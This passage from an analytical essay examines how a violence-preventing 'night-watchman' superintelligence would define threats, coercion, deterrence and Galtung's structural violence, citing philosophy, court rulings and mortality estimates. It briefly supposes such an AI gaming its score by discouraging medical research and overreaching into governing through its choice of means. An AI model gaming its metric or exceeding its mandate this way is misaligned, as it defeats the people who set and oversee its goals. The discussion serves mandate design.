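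A machine's job would be quite different under the two ideas. The man at the fence has made a threat that he can withdraw. But latent violence may exist where nobody has threatened anybody, as in a city close to rioting. There the machine could only act on people who have done nothing yet, for instance by imposing a curfew or confiscating their weapons.

Galtung wanted a concept of violence "specific enough to serve as a basis for concrete action". Defining violence as constraint on human action is too broad for that. A landlord who raises the rent constrains his tenants, and so does a teacher who will fail anyone who hands in an essay late. Anyone tasked with preventing violence would need to distinguish them from a man who threatens someone with a knife.

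### What makes a proposal a threat

Robert Nozick, who popularised the night-watchman state, also wrote the most influential modern account of coercion, in an essay published in 1969. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, which simplifies it slightly, he held that one person, P, coerces another, Q, if and only if:

1. P aims to keep Q from choosing to do some action A.
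2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. The claim indicates that if Q does A, P will bring about some consequence that makes doing A less desirable to Q than not doing it.
4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Part of Q's reason for not doing A is to make that consequence less likely.

In the fence case, A is leaving the posts where they are, and the threatened consequence is a stabbing. All six conditions hold, and they would hold even if the man were bluffing, because Q only has to believe him.

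The last two conditions require the threat to work. If the neighbour refuses to move the fence, Nozick would say that the man only attempted to coerce him. This makes sense for a philosopher asking whether the neighbour acted freely, but a watchman that waited for the victim to give in would be too late to protect him. A watchman's mandate should therefore include only the first four conditions.

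A deeper problem with the third condition is that offers can have the same structure as threats. A robber can say "Your money or your life", but so can a pharmaceutical company selling the only cure for a fatal disease. To tell threats from offers, we compare the proposal with a *baseline* situation. The proposal is a threat if the outcome the recipient likes less would leave her worse off than the baseline, and an offer if it wouldn't. The robber is threatening his victim because she would normally keep her purse and come to no harm. A travel agent is only making an offer, since a customer who doesn't pay for a holiday normally doesn't get one.

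This works as long as everyone agrees on what is normal. In Nozick's best-known counterexample, a slave owner beats his slave every day. One morning he proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. Whether this is an offer or a threat depends on whether the daily beating counts as normal.

Hillel Steiner's scheme, which *Coercive Offers* sets out and criticises, makes the answer easy to calculate. Let *a* be how good things are for the slave if he does the task, *b* how good they are if he refuses, and *n* the baseline. In an offer, *a* > *b* = *n*. In a threat, *n* > *a* > *b*. Suppose an ordinary day without a beating scores 0, a day with the extra task −2, and a day with a beating −10. Then *a* is −2 and *b* is −10, whichever baseline we choose.

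| Baseline | *n* | Order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What usually happens (a beating) | −10 | *a* > *b* = *n* | Offer |
| What ought to happen (no beating) | 0 | *n* > *a* > *b* | Threat |

The owner's words and the slave's options are the same in both rows. Steiner's own baseline was what would have happened without the proposal, so his scheme gives the first answer, which is hard to accept. *Coercive Offers* raises a different objection, that some offers are so poor that the recipient would rather refuse, so *b* can be greater than *a*.

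When the usual and moral baselines differ, Nozick used whichever one the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer the moral one, which makes the proposal a threat. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* recounts Nozick's case of a drug dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 and one day demands an unpleasant favour as well. We may suppose that the dealer morally should supply nothing, but the addict would prefer the usual arrangement, so Nozick uses that baseline and calls this a threat too.

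According to the ethics handout *Coercion* (2026), Harry Frankfurt objected that a shopkeeper who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than before, though he is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", which is roughly how things would go if the person making the proposal contributed nothing. Michael Gorr wanted the recipient's preferences to decide every case. But most people would prefer free electricity, so on his view a power company that cuts off customers who don't pay would be coercing them. Alan Wertheimer argued that P threatens Q when P proposes to make Q worse off than Q ought to be, which often means violating Q's rights. The threat coerces Q only if Q also has no reasonable choice but to give in.

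Wertheimer's answer is probably the most plausible as an account of ordinary coercion, but for a watchman it brings back the list of rights that narrow definitions of violence were meant to avoid. More simply, the machine could ignore the baseline and check whether the consequence P says he will impose if Q refuses would itself be violence. A beating is violence, so the slave owner is making a threat, however often he beats people. Withholding heroin and raising the price of bread are not violence. This test is close to the older view of coercion that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces through Aquinas, Hobbes and Kant, who connected coercion with force and the power to punish.

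This shortcut fails for people who make threats in self-defense. A woman alone in a farmhouse shouts through the door that she will shoot anyone who breaks in. The consequence she threatens is certainly violent, but few people would want a machine to silence her.

### How the law draws the line

International law deals with the farmhouse problem by linking the legality of a threat to the legality of the threatened act. The UN Charter requires members to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against the territory or political independence of any state. The International Court of Justice (1996), the UN's principal court, applied this rule to nuclear weapons after the General Assembly asked whether international law ever permits a state to threaten or use them.

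The judges held that if using force would be illegal for any reason, so is threatening to use it. A state may not threaten to invade its neighbour to gain territory or to make it follow a particular political or economic path. It may announce that it will defend itself if attacked, provided the defence would be lawful. A watchman could adopt the same rule, but it would need to know which uses of force are lawful before it could recognise an unlawful threat.

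Some states argued that merely possessing nuclear weapons is an unlawful threat. The Court accepted that possession may show a readiness to use them, and that deterrence works only if the intention to use them is credible. Whether this is an illegal threat depends on how the state intends to use the weapons. It is illegal if they are meant for aggression, or for defence that would inevitably be unnecessary or disproportionate.

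The judges split seven to seven on the main question, and the president's casting vote decided it. The Court held that threatening or using nuclear weapons would "generally" break the law of armed conflict, but said it could not decide whether this would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. Trident Ploughshares, a campaign against Britain's nuclear weapons, has published the argument that this ruling makes deterrence illegal. That goes further than the Court, which found no universal ban on nuclear weapons and said it could not ignore the policy of deterrence that many states had followed for years.

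The extreme case matters most for deterrence. A machine with a standing order to prevent violence can't leave that case undecided, as a court can, because if it leaves the missiles in their silos while it decides, it has in practice allowed deterrence to continue.

Domestic law has to deal with smaller threats, and with people who may not realise they are making one. Billy Counterman, the defendant in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to C. W., a singer he had never met. Each time she blocked him, he opened a new account. Some messages were ordinary ("Good morning sweetheart"), some implied that he was watching her, and one told her to die. She stopped walking alone and cancelled performances, although the state's only evidence that he had ever followed her was his own claims.

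The Supreme Court threw out the conviction because the Colorado courts had asked only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, agreed that whether a statement is a threat depends on what it conveys to the person who receives it, not on what the sender had in mind. "I am going to kill you for showing up late" is usually not a threat, because the listener can tell it is a joke. But to punish someone for a threat, the state must also prove that he was at least reckless, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threatening violence. Kagan argued that without this requirement, people would avoid saying harmless things for fear of ending up in court.

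In separate opinions, which FindLaw reproduces, Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Amy Coney Barrett disagreed about how much the speaker's intent matters. Sotomayor thought that threatening someone is by its nature an intentional act. She worried about a teenager who sends a classmate violent song lyrics, and about outsiders misreading the way minorities speak. Barrett, dissenting, would have kept Colorado's test because a threat does the same injury whatever the speaker intended.

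Barrett's argument is stronger for an AI protecting people than for a court. C. W. was just as frightened whether or not Counterman understood how he sounded, and an AI could block his messages without deciding whether he deserved prison. But Kagan's worry would still apply, because someone who knows that a superintelligence reads his messages for threats will probably make fewer jokes about killing his friends, even if it never does more than delete a message.

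### Deterrence and ultimatums

If threats count as violence, and displaying weapons counts as a threat, then nuclear deterrence is continuous violence, because its purpose is to make other governments afraid to act. An AI ordered to stop violence would have to dismantle it, and do so carefully. Disarming one side first would leave the other free to attack, and a side that expected to lose its missiles might use them while it could.

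This might not be a bad result. The International Court of Justice held that the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then 182 states, are obliged both to negotiate nuclear disarmament and to achieve it. But the nuclear powers have been slow to disarm, and Neyman's treaty needs their signatures. Before agreeing to a machine for "preventing violence", a government would want to know whether it was also agreeing to give up its deterrent.

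Now suppose that threats don't count. A large country masses its army on the border of a small one and demands a province. The small country's president sees that her army is outmatched and signs a treaty giving it up. No soldier has fired a shot, so the machine has nothing to prevent. If the machine treats the treaty as valid, the province now belongs to the large country, and the machine will stop the small one from taking it back by force. Hobbes would have accepted this result, because he held that "covenants extorted by fear are valid", at least when someone makes them to save his life and no sovereign forbids them.

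Both results assume that threats of war still work, but a machine that reliably prevented attacks would make most of them fail. Nozick's fourth condition requires Q to find the threat credible. If the president knows that the machine will stop the invasion, she can ignore the deadline. Neyman imagines the machine telling Russia that an invasion of Poland won't succeed and, if Russia invades anyway, destroying its weapons without injuring anybody. Poland would then have little reason to give in to an ultimatum. Threats of nuclear attack would also lose their credibility if the machine could stop every missile.

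Threats would still work wherever the machine's protection had gaps. If the treaty let China invade Taiwan, China could credibly threaten to do so, and it would be odd to forbid the threat while permitting the war. If the machine left murder to the police, a government could also threaten to kill a foreign minister's children. And in the first years, before the machine had stopped an invasion, a president with a hostile army on her border might not want to rely on it to protect her country.

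A sensible mandate would therefore probably prohibit demands backed by a threat of violence, at least when the violence would be large enough for the machine to stop, but not the possession of weapons alone. This would cover ultimatums and allow most deterrence until governments trusted the machine enough to disarm. It wouldn't satisfy Galtung, because people would still live in fear of the missiles. Some cases would also be unclear, since a general who silently moves his army to the border may be making a demand that everyone understands.

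### Extortion without force

Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* would go further and have the machine prevent "underhanded negotiation tactics" such as extortion. One example it gives is an American threat to draw Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. Asking whether the threatened act would be violent doesn't settle this case, so the baseline problem arises again.

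The American proposal is a threat if the baseline is what usually happens, because the US government doesn't normally draw Muhammad and would be making the other side worse off. If the baseline is what the Muslim countries have a right to, the answer depends on whether they have a right that foreigners not draw him. The US government would probably say they don't, and many of the Muslim countries' governments would say they do. An AI classifying the proposal would have to take a side in this dispute over blasphemy.

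Defining extortion by motive might avoid this problem, but the definition would also cover most strikes. Extortion would be a threat to do something you wouldn't otherwise want to do, purely to gain leverage. The United States has no interest in the drawings themselves and would make them only because they hurt, and this seems to be what makes the tactic ugly. But workers who threaten to walk out don't usually want to lose a month's pay, and a country may threaten a tariff that would hurt its own consumers. Economic pressure raises enough problems to need its own section.

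A commenter who objected to this duty said that the phrase was ambiguous and that most nations wouldn't want to give up such tactics anyway. These objections reinforce each other. A government might give up a clearly specified tactic, or accept a vague rule when the stakes are low, but it is unlikely to let an AI it can't overrule decide which of its bargaining methods are fair.

The commenter who asked what would replace war as the last resort came closer to a workable baseline. He suggested that countries on Earth could fall back on present property rights plus a ban on war. A machine could measure threats against this baseline too, since it would only need to know who holds what. But the rule favours whoever holds the land when it takes effect. If a country had seized a province the year before, the victim's demand to return it or face war would count as a threat, while the refusal of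 the country that seized it would not. The commenter also pointed out that the rule would be little help in space, where nobody owns anything yet.

### Threats and predictions

Someone who makes a threat communicates with his victim, but a machine may predict an attack without any communication, from a person's movements, purchases or moods. Judging by the arithmetic, a machine that can predict attacks probably still needs to consider threats.

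These numbers are invented. Suppose there are 8 billion people and 1 in 10,000 of them is about to attack somebody, which makes 800,000 attackers. Suppose also that the machine's detector catches 99.9% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

- It flags 799,200 of the attackers and misses 800.
- There are 7,999,200,000 other people, and it flags 7,999,200 of them.
- In total it flags 8,798,400 people, of whom about 91% were not going to attack anyone.

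So about ten of every eleven people flagged are innocent, even though the detector is right 99.9% of the time about both attackers and non-attackers. This is because, as with the knife buyers, the innocent outnumber the attackers, here by almost 10,000 to one. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 for half of the people flagged to be attackers, and to about 1 in a million for 99% of them to be.

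If the same detector screens only people who have threatened violence, and 1 in 20 of them means it (again an invented number), then 500 out of 10,000 are about to attack. The detector flags 499 or 500 of them, and wrongly flags nine or ten of the other 9,500. Fewer than 2% of the people it flags are now harmless, and even they have made a threat, which is a better reason to question them than purchases that happened to look suspicious.

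This is a strong reason to treat stated threats as a separate trigger, but they can't be the only trigger. A competent bomber doesn't announce his plans, so an AI that acted only on threats would miss the people who most want to succeed. Others would learn to keep quiet.

A flag could lead to a second test instead of detention. If the second test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, the machine would still flag about 8,000 innocent people and roughly 798,000 attackers, so only 1% of the people still flagged would be innocent. But the mistakes probably wouldn't be independent. For example, a crime novelist who has spent the week reading about poisons may look just as suspicious on the second test.

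## Is avoidable poverty violence?

One man in the fence quarrel picks up a knife. Suppose the other man instead dies of tuberculosis at 40, because the nearest clinic is a day's walk away and a course of antibiotics costs more than he earns in a month. Nobody attacked or threatened him, and nobody wanted him dead. An AI using one of the narrow definitions would have no violence to prevent. The best-known wide definition counts his death as violence, even though there is no attacker to stop.

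Galtung proposed this definition in the 1969 article where he also treated threats as violence. He wrote that violence is present if people are "being influenced so that their actual somatic and mental realizations are below their potential ...". "Somatic" means bodily, and a person's realizations are roughly what they manage to be and do, such as staying alive, keeping their health and learning to read. He therefore counts as violence anything that creates a gap between how people's lives go and how they could have gone, or stops that gap from closing.

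How well a life could have gone depends on the knowledge and resources available at the time. Galtung's example is tuberculosis. Doctors could do little to treat it in the eighteenth century, so a death from it then was probably not violence. The same death in 1969 was violence, because by then the world had the medicine to prevent it. Likewise, a life expectancy of thirty was not a sign of violence in the Stone Age but would be one today.

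Galtung thought that deaths from earthquakes did not yet count as violence, because nobody could avoid them, but that they might count "the day after tomorrow". In a footnote he added that if some people live in solid concrete houses and others in shacks that collapse at the first tremor, as in western Sicily, the difference in housing can be violence even though the earthquake is unavoidable. He said it was another matter whether this justifies calling the people at the top of such a society assassins.

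Someone also has to decide which mental potentials count. Galtung's rough guide was whether nearly everyone values the thing in question. People almost everywhere value literacy, so it is violence if fewer people can read than could have learned to. The guide doesn't apply the same way to being Christian, because the value of that is controversial, and Galtung did not count it as violence when few people are Christian. He admitted that this guide was "by no means satisfactory". It works worst in the cases where an AI would most need it, such as a society that keeps girls out of school because many of its members see no point in teaching them.

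### Why he rejected the narrow definition

Galtung objected to the narrow definition of violence mainly because of what it implies about peace. He took peace to be the absence of violence. If violence means only deliberate injury to someone's body or health, then a country where the poor starve can still be at peace. "Highly unacceptable social orders would still be compatible with peace," he wrote. He wanted a wider concept that was a logical extension of the narrow one, not just a list of things he disapproved of. Under the wider concept, avoidable tuberculosis counts as violence because, like a stabbing, it leaves the victim with less life than he could have had.

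One can avoid this argument's conclusion by defining peace more narrowly, so that a country can be peaceful and still horribly unjust. Galtung considered giving up the word "peace", but kept it because it had come to inspire something like religious devotion. That may be a good reason for a peace movement to keep the word, but it is a poor one for treaty drafters, who need a term that hostile governments will interpret in the same way.

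Galtung's most influential distinction is between *direct* violence, which an identifiable person commits, and *structural* violence, which has no such perpetrator. One husband beating his wife is direct violence, while a million husbands keeping a million wives in ignorance is structural violence. *Revisiting structural violence* (Chisari, 2025) contrasts a murder with a child leaving school to support his family. Both harms could have been avoided, but only the murder has a culprit. Galtung's other examples of structural violence include a society where the upper classes live twice as long as the lower classes, and a world economy that leaves people to starve as surely as a siege would.

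Galtung's definition of violence doesn't require intention. He thought intention mattered for guilt, and that ethical systems built around guilt tend to catch "the small fry" while the big fish get away. By contrast, even Harris's "negative acts" require someone to be responsible for them.

Galtung called the absence of direct violence *negative peace* and the absence of structural violence *positive peace*, or social justice. Neyman's watchman and Forethought's are both designed to produce negative peace. Positive peace would require a fair distribution of income, schooling and medicine, and above all of the power to decide who gets them.

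### How to count deaths without killers

If structural violence kills people, researchers should be able to estimate how many. In 1971 Galtung and Høivik suggested a common unit for comparing "violence that is anonymous and violence that has an author". They preferred counting years of life lost rather than deaths, because they thought a child's death was a greater loss than an adult's. They proposed comparing the actual world with a potential one in which people still die, but not in wars or from the way their society distributes wealth and power.

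In *An Empirical Table of Structural Violence*, Köhler and Alcock (1976) returned to counting deaths, now for the whole world. They wanted to compare the size of direct and structural violence, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *Structural Violence* (2015). The Context Institute, which later repeated the calculation with newer data, describes the method as follows.

1. Plot each country's life expectancy against its national income per person. Among poor countries, life expectancy climbs steeply with income. Among rich ones it hardly changes.
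2. Find the life expectancy on this curve at the world's average income. This is how long people would live, other things being equal, if every country were equally rich. In 1979 the average income was about $2,400 and the life expectancy 70 years.
3. Estimate a country's deaths in a year by dividing its population by its life expectancy. If people live for 50 years on average, about one in 50 dies each year.
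4. Do the same with the egalitarian life expectancy and subtract. With population *P* and life expectancy *L*, the extra deaths are *P*/*L* − *P*/70.
5. Add up the results for all countries.

In 1979 India had 677 million people and a life expectancy of 52 years. Dividing the population by the life expectancy gives about 13 million deaths that year. With a life expectancy of 70, the same calculation gives about 9.7 million. The difference, 3.3 million, is an estimate of how many Indians died that year because the world's wealth was so unevenly spread.

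Köhler and Alcock estimated 14 million extra deaths worldwide in 1965, or 23% of all deaths. The Context Institute's figure for 1979 was 11 million, or 15%. About three-quarters of the improvement came from China, where life expectancy rose from 50 to 64.

A third estimate, from *The Demography of Structural Violence* (Høivik, 1977), is higher, at 18 million deaths a year. Høivik took 72 years as the world's potential life expectancy in 1970 and 53 as the actual one. The 19 years lost are 26% of the potential, and in a population of stable size the same percentage of deaths is due to structural violence.

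The lowest of the three estimates of deaths from structural violence is about 13 times the WHO's total for homicide and war in 2000, which was 830,000 deaths. The ratio is rough because the years don't match, but a machine that took on structural violence would still have a much bigger job than one that prevented every murder and every war. Neyman's watchman leaves murder to the police, so its mandate would grow by even more.

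The estimates have three weaknesses. First, the division in the third step is accurate only if a population is stable in size. India's was growing fast and had many young people, so fewer Indians died each year than the formula implies. Second, the method ignores inequality inside countries, which Galtung and Høivik had proposed to study. Third, it assumes that higher incomes would improve health in poor countries as much as they did in rich ones. Libya and some other oil exporters had high incomes but low life expectancy, which suggests that this assumption is sometimes wrong. The Context Institute answers that much third-world poverty began with conquest, after which the victors kept the land and wrote the tax laws. That supports the claim that human institutions are to blame, but it doesn't show how many lives a different distribution would have saved.

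A more basic difficulty is choosing a standard for India's potential life expectancy. In 1979 the egalitarian life expectancy was 70, the average in industrial countries was 72, and Iceland, Japan and Sweden had reached 76. Any of these figures could reasonably serve as the standard.

| Standard for India in 1979 | Life expectancy | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Equal income for all countries | 70 | 3.3 million |
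| Average of the industrial countries | 72 | 3.6 million |
| The longest-lived countries | 76 | 4.1 million |

The last row has about 800,000 more victims than the first, although the same people die on the same days. The standard also changes over time, even if nobody chooses a different one. Alcock and Köhler (1979), in *Structural Violence at the World Level*, found that life expectancy in rich countries did not rise noticeably with wealth at any one time, but as these countries all grew richer over the years, it rose by about a year for every 18% increase in wealth. The best achievable life expectancy therefore keeps rising, and a poor country can fall further short of it even while its own people live longer.

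### What a superintelligence would do to the potential

Galtung saw that his definition had this consequence. He wrote that violence, being the gap between the actual and the potential, can increase either because the potential rises or because the actual falls. He then set the first possibility aside to discuss latent violence. But in a footnote he called the scientist "a crucial person", because anyone who makes something newly possible raises the potential.

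He did not write about AI, so applying this to a superintelligence is an inference. A superintelligence would presumably be the greatest scientist in history. Suppose that within a week of being switched on, it knew how to give everyone 120 years of life (an invented figure) with existing resources. By Köhler and Alcock's formula, extra deaths in the India of 1979 would then rise from 3.3 million a year to 7.4 million, so violence there would have more than doubled before anyone had done anything to anyone. Japan, which was above the old standard, would now have victims too.

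Galtung also held that violence is present when a group monopolises knowledge or resources, or uses them for other purposes, so that people live worse than they could. A night watchman that understands cancer but spends its time looking for bombs is using its knowledge for other purposes, and so are the governments that gave it that job. By this definition, a machine can't obey an order to prevent violence and do nothing else, because doing nothing else is violence. It would end up running hospitals and farms, as it would under Harris's definition.

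A machine scored on the gap between people's potential and actual lives might also shrink that gap by keeping the potential low. Destroying vaccines wouldn't help its score, since Galtung counts destroying the means of a better life as direct violence, but he has no such rule against declining to discover a vaccine. The machine would therefore score best by doing no medical research and discouraging everyone else's. Its designers could avoid this by scoring it only on how well people actually live, but then they would no longer be measuring violence, and the machine's task would be to improve the world in general.

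Galtung's proposal for measuring potential lifespan creates a related problem. He doubted that the oldest person alive could define it, and proposed using the average lifespan in whichever part of society benefits fully from the knowledge "already available". By this measure, a secret cure doesn't raise the potential until the first patients get it. A machine with limited supplies could therefore keep measured violence down by treating no one until it could treat everyone.

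Galtung's defenders could answer some of this. He allowed for a lag while new knowledge spreads, so a machine that found a cure would not be guilty of violence immediately, though the lag would have to be short if the machine could also build the factories. A better answer is that a benefit belongs to the potential only if people can get it without an unacceptable risk. If nobody can tell whether a superintelligence in charge of all the hospitals would ever give them back, its medical help may not be possible in this sense. This would excuse a narrow watchman for as long as the doubt lasted, but not one whose makers knew that it could safely do more.

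The other solution is to keep the standard fixed. In 1990 Galtung redescribed violence as "avoidable insults to basic human needs" (quoted in Chisari). More insults become avoidable as medicine improves, but few people would call living to 120 a basic need. In *Perspectives on Violence* (1983), the economist Kenneth Boulding, a friendly critic of Galtung's, was willing to start from a human being's genetic potential, which he put at an average of 70 to 80 years. Davidad's formula similarly requires only baseline access to resources.

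A fixed standard gives the machine a task it can finish. But if the rich began living to 120 while everyone else died at 75, a machine using Boulding's figure would detect no problem. Galtung would have called this gap a clear case of violence, and many people who reject his definition would still want someone to address it.

Even a machine that shared everything out equally would fall short of Galtung's ideal, because he thought the main thing people lacked was a say in the distribution. He complained that human rights, as usually understood, are compatible with paternalism, in which those in power distribute "anything but ultimate power over the distributions". A superintelligence that fed the world on its own authority would hold more of that power than any ruling class ever has. Neyman's provision for the major powers to amend or retire the watchman would help a little, but it leaves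 out people who live elsewhere.

### Boulding, Coady and the complaint that everything becomes violence

Boulding thought that "structural violence" had at first meant only whatever shortens life, but had come to mean "almost anything the author did not like". Some of Galtung's examples support this criticism. He lists poor access to transport as physical violence, alongside prisons and chains, if it keeps most people at home while a few can travel. He thought that rewards could be violent too, and cited writers who believed that consumer society narrows people's lives by making it so pleasant to buy things. An AI that took this definition literally would treat bus timetables and advertising as part of its task of preventing violence.

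A broad concept of violence does less harm in research than in an AI's mandate. A sociologist who calls a bad bus service violent may write a useful article, and readers who disagree can ignore it. *Inequality, Culture, and Violence* (Hillesund and Østby, 2026) points out that conflict researchers mostly haven't tried to measure structural violence as such, because the concept is too broad. They study particular inequalities instead, such as those in income or political power. Whoever writes the AI's instructions would probably also have to name particular inequalities, and such a list is close to the "list of undesirables" that Galtung had hoped to avoid.

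In his 1977 article *Twelve Friendly Quarrels with Johan Galtung*, Boulding also objects that the word "violence" misrepresents the causes of poverty. As Hillesund and Østby summarise it, the word likens poverty to a thug beating someone up, although quite different processes create and sustain the two. Boulding feared that the comparison would draw attention away from structures that really do lead people to fight. Treating poverty and physical violence as one problem would also make both harder to address.

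Boulding also offered a good test for telling the two apart, which is whether those who cause the harm would be glad if it didn't happen. Cigarette companies shorten many lives, but they would be glad to learn that smoking was harmless, because the deaths are a by-product of their business. An assassin intends the death, so he would be displeased to learn that his victim was wearing a bulletproof vest. Most of what Galtung calls structural violence is a by-product, as it is for the cigarette companies. For example, a landlord whose tenants' children die young would usually be glad if they lived, provided it cost him nothing.

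Some cases fall in between. An employer who can pay low wages only because his workers are hungry may not want them to suffer, but he needs them to have no alternative. He would resist their being given free bread, though the cigarette company would not resist a harmless cigarette. Not everyone who benefits from poverty therefore passes Boulding's test, and Galtung could fairly ask how many such employers there are.

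In 1983 Boulding conceded that the concept had "some validity", because some people have the power to make decisions that would reduce poverty and don't make them. His doubt was practical. He argued that we can often identify the decisions that would wipe out a disease, but that it is much harder to find the ones that would end poverty, or to tell malice from incompetence when nobody makes them. This doubt is much weaker for a superintelligence, which would be good at finding such decisions, though it would still have to get people to carry them out.

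The lack of an attacker matters most here, because a watchman can catch a wrist or disable a tank but can't restrain a wage structure. Paul Farmer, a medical anthropologist who used Galtung's concept to explain the spread of AIDS among poor Haitians, said that the people who exert structural violence are "everyone who belongs to a certain social order". Chisari reports that Farmer's critics complain that such a broad category makes it difficult to identify who is responsible. If everyone is responsible, the machine has nobody in particular to restrain and can only change the rules that everyone lives under, such as taxes, land law and the price of medicine. It would then be governing, even though the argument for a night watchman was that it would not govern.

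The wider job would be less intrusive in one respect, because the machine would know less about each person, but it would control far more of their lives. To find a man with a kitchen knife, the machine has to see into people's kitchens. To find structural violence, it mostly needs life tables, school records and wage statistics, which governments already publish.

Coady had already faulted wide definitions for condemning too much in his encyclopedia entry, and he attacked structural violence in his 2008 book *Morality and Political Violence*. In *Structural Violence*, the philosopher Mark Vorobej calls this critique "surprisingly hostile" and argues that a careful reading of Galtung undercuts each of Coady's points. Galtung's article does support a reply to at least the objection about condemnation. He separated violence from guilt, warned against accusing people of structural violence they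 never intended, and declined to call those at the top assassins, so readers who still hear an accusation are partly responsible for that reading.

But Galtung can't completely separate the word "violence" from condemnation, because he was relying on that condemnation. He wanted avoidable hunger to get the attention that war gets, and people attend to war because they think killing is so bad. Careful reading is even less help in answering the charge that his definition covers too much, because the bus service example is in the article itself.

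### Opposing both kinds at once

A mandate that counts hunger and murder in the same units could lead an AI to trade one for the other. If shooting a thousand landowners would get food to a million peasants, the AI would favour shooting them. Chinese life expectancy rose from 50 to 64 over a period that included the Cultural Revolution, when mobs and soldiers killed a great many people. An AI that simply added up the two kinds of violence might have judged the period a great success and not tried to stop the mobs.

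Galtung thought researchers should make such calculations, but he refused to base political action on them. He guessed that the Cuban revolution had caused less direct violence than the structural violence it prevented, though he called this an impression that needed evidence. If the only rule were to reduce total violence, he argued, any action that lowered the total a little would be acceptable, and nobody would look for a better one. Such a rule would also leave out the chance that one kind of violence leads to more of both in the future. He wanted people to oppose direct and structural violence together, and warned that those who give up peace for justice, or justice for peace, often end up with neither.

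The first of these reasons is weaker for a superintelligence, which could search for the best action and would not stop at the first improvement. The second reason still holds, and so does an older objection that Galtung mentions only in passing, that a year of one person's life may not simply cancel a year of another's.

Galtung's own rule, "oppose both", also gives no answer when no action reduces both kinds of violence. It is good advice when such an action exists, and he had high hopes for non-violent resistance. But suppose hungry villagers are about to storm a guarded granary. If the machine stops them, it upholds the structure that starves them, and if it stands aside, people will die in the fighting. It could open the granary itself, but only if its mandate lets it take someone else's property. Galtung admitted the difficulty for highly repressive societies and said we should be slow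 to judge people who fail to achieve both goals. A machine's makers would have to rank the goals before switching it on.

### Does inequality lead to violence?

Someone who rejects Galtung's definition may still think that inequality causes fighting, which would give a watchman with a narrow mandate a practical reason to care about it. Hillesund and Østby reviewed the statistical research on inequality and violence within countries. They found that inequality between individuals is a poor predictor of civil war. It is associated with riots, strikes, assassinations and guerrilla warfare, but most of these links disappear once researchers account for social mobility.

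The evidence on inequality between ethnic or other cultural groups is much stronger. Civil war and most other kinds of political violence that researchers have examined are more likely when a group is poorer than its neighbours or shut out of government. People seem to fight over inequality mainly when it divides "us" from "them", which fits Galtung's later idea of cultural violence, the beliefs that make injury or injustice look acceptable. However, few of the studies have designs that can establish causation.

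An older idea of Galtung's has less empirical support. In 1964 he predicted that the most aggressive groups would be those that rank high in some respects and low in others, such as educated people without political rights, because they have both a grievance and the means to act on it. He thought people at the bottom in every respect would be too isolated to rebel. Most later studies suggest instead that civil war is most likely where a group is both poor and excluded from power. Groups with mixed rankings do seem more prone to other kinds of conflict, such as peaceful protest or fighting between communities. Hillesund and Østby think it is too early to discard the idea.

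A peacekeeping AI would need to know whether Galtung or the later studies are right. If Galtung is right, giving an oppressed group schools but no votes could start a war, so the AI should advise governments to improve all of the group's conditions at once. If the later studies are right, any improvement helps.

Suppose the AI concludes that the surest way to prevent a civil war is to give an excluded minority a third of the cabinet. A narrow definition of violence doesn't forbid this, because it specifies only what the AI must prevent and not how. An AI free to choose its means could end up redistributing power and land to stop murders. The drafters would need a separate rule about means, for instance that the AI may block attacks and publish what it knows about their causes, but may not remove the causes itself.

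### What the narrow definition leaves standing

Galtung's best argument is that preventing direct violence can protect a society that harms people in other ways. He warned that people who care only about direct violence drift into accepting "law and order" societies, where violence sits in the system like tension in a compressed spring. In a country where a few families own all the farmland, for example, the owners might live to 80 and their labourers to 45. Nobody beats the labourers, and they are free to leave, but they have nowhere to go. A watchman who detected every act of direct violence would still report that this country was at peace.

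In the past, fear of revolt might have led the families to raise wages or give up some land, and if it didn't, the labourers might have taken the land by force. A watchman with a narrow mandate would remove that fear. It would stop every revolt, without cruelty or taking sides, and the families could keep everything for as long as the machine ran.

There is some historical reason to take this seriously. Hillesund and Østby describe the historian Walter Scheidel's argument that inequality has fallen sharply only after violent upheavals: mass warfare, revolution, state collapse and plague. They also cite Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, who studied inheritance taxes in nineteen countries over two centuries and concluded that governments taxed the rich heavily because mass warfare created demands for equal sacrifice. A machine that ended war and revolution would remove most of the upheavals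 Scheidel lists, and a competent one would probably prevent plague too.

The evidence is mixed. Hillesund and Østby also report a study of 161 countries between 1960 and 2014 in which civil wars increased inequality, with the peak five to ten years after the fighting ended. The poor usually suffer most in a war, so it would be odd to preserve wars for their benefit. Many revolutions have also replaced one set of masters with another, as Galtung himself pointed out. Under the watchman, the labourers could still strike and boycott, and they could vote if the country held elections. These methods might work better than before if nobody could use gunfire to suppress them.

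This argument doesn't require calling the families violent, since one can define violence as an attack and still say that the labourers suffer an injustice. But in an ordinary state, a narrow definition leaves other people to deal with injustice, and they have sometimes done so by force. Under a watchman that nobody can defeat, they could never do so again. Drafters who keep the narrow definition would therefore owe the labourers something in return, such as davidad's guarantee of basic resources or a say in amending the mandate that doesn't depend on the families' consent.

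## Is a cyberattack violence?

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, infected the computers of an Iranian nuclear plant and changed how fast its centrifuges spun. This seriously damaged the centrifuges and set Iran back years, but nobody was physically hurt. If a saboteur had smashed the same centrifuges with a sledgehammer instead, most people would probably call it violence, at least against property.

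A night watchman that ignored cyberattacks would leave people free to use them to crash aircraft and open dams. But if it treated every cyberattack as violence, it would have to stop a teenager from guessing his sister's password.

### Can code hurt anyone?

Thomas Rid is the best-known sceptic about cyber violence. In 2012 he argued that no cyberattack had been an act of war and that none was likely to be, because an act of war must be political, a means to an end and at least potentially lethal. After critics replied, he explained more fully in *More Attacks, Less Violence* (2013) why he thought code and violence fit together poorly.

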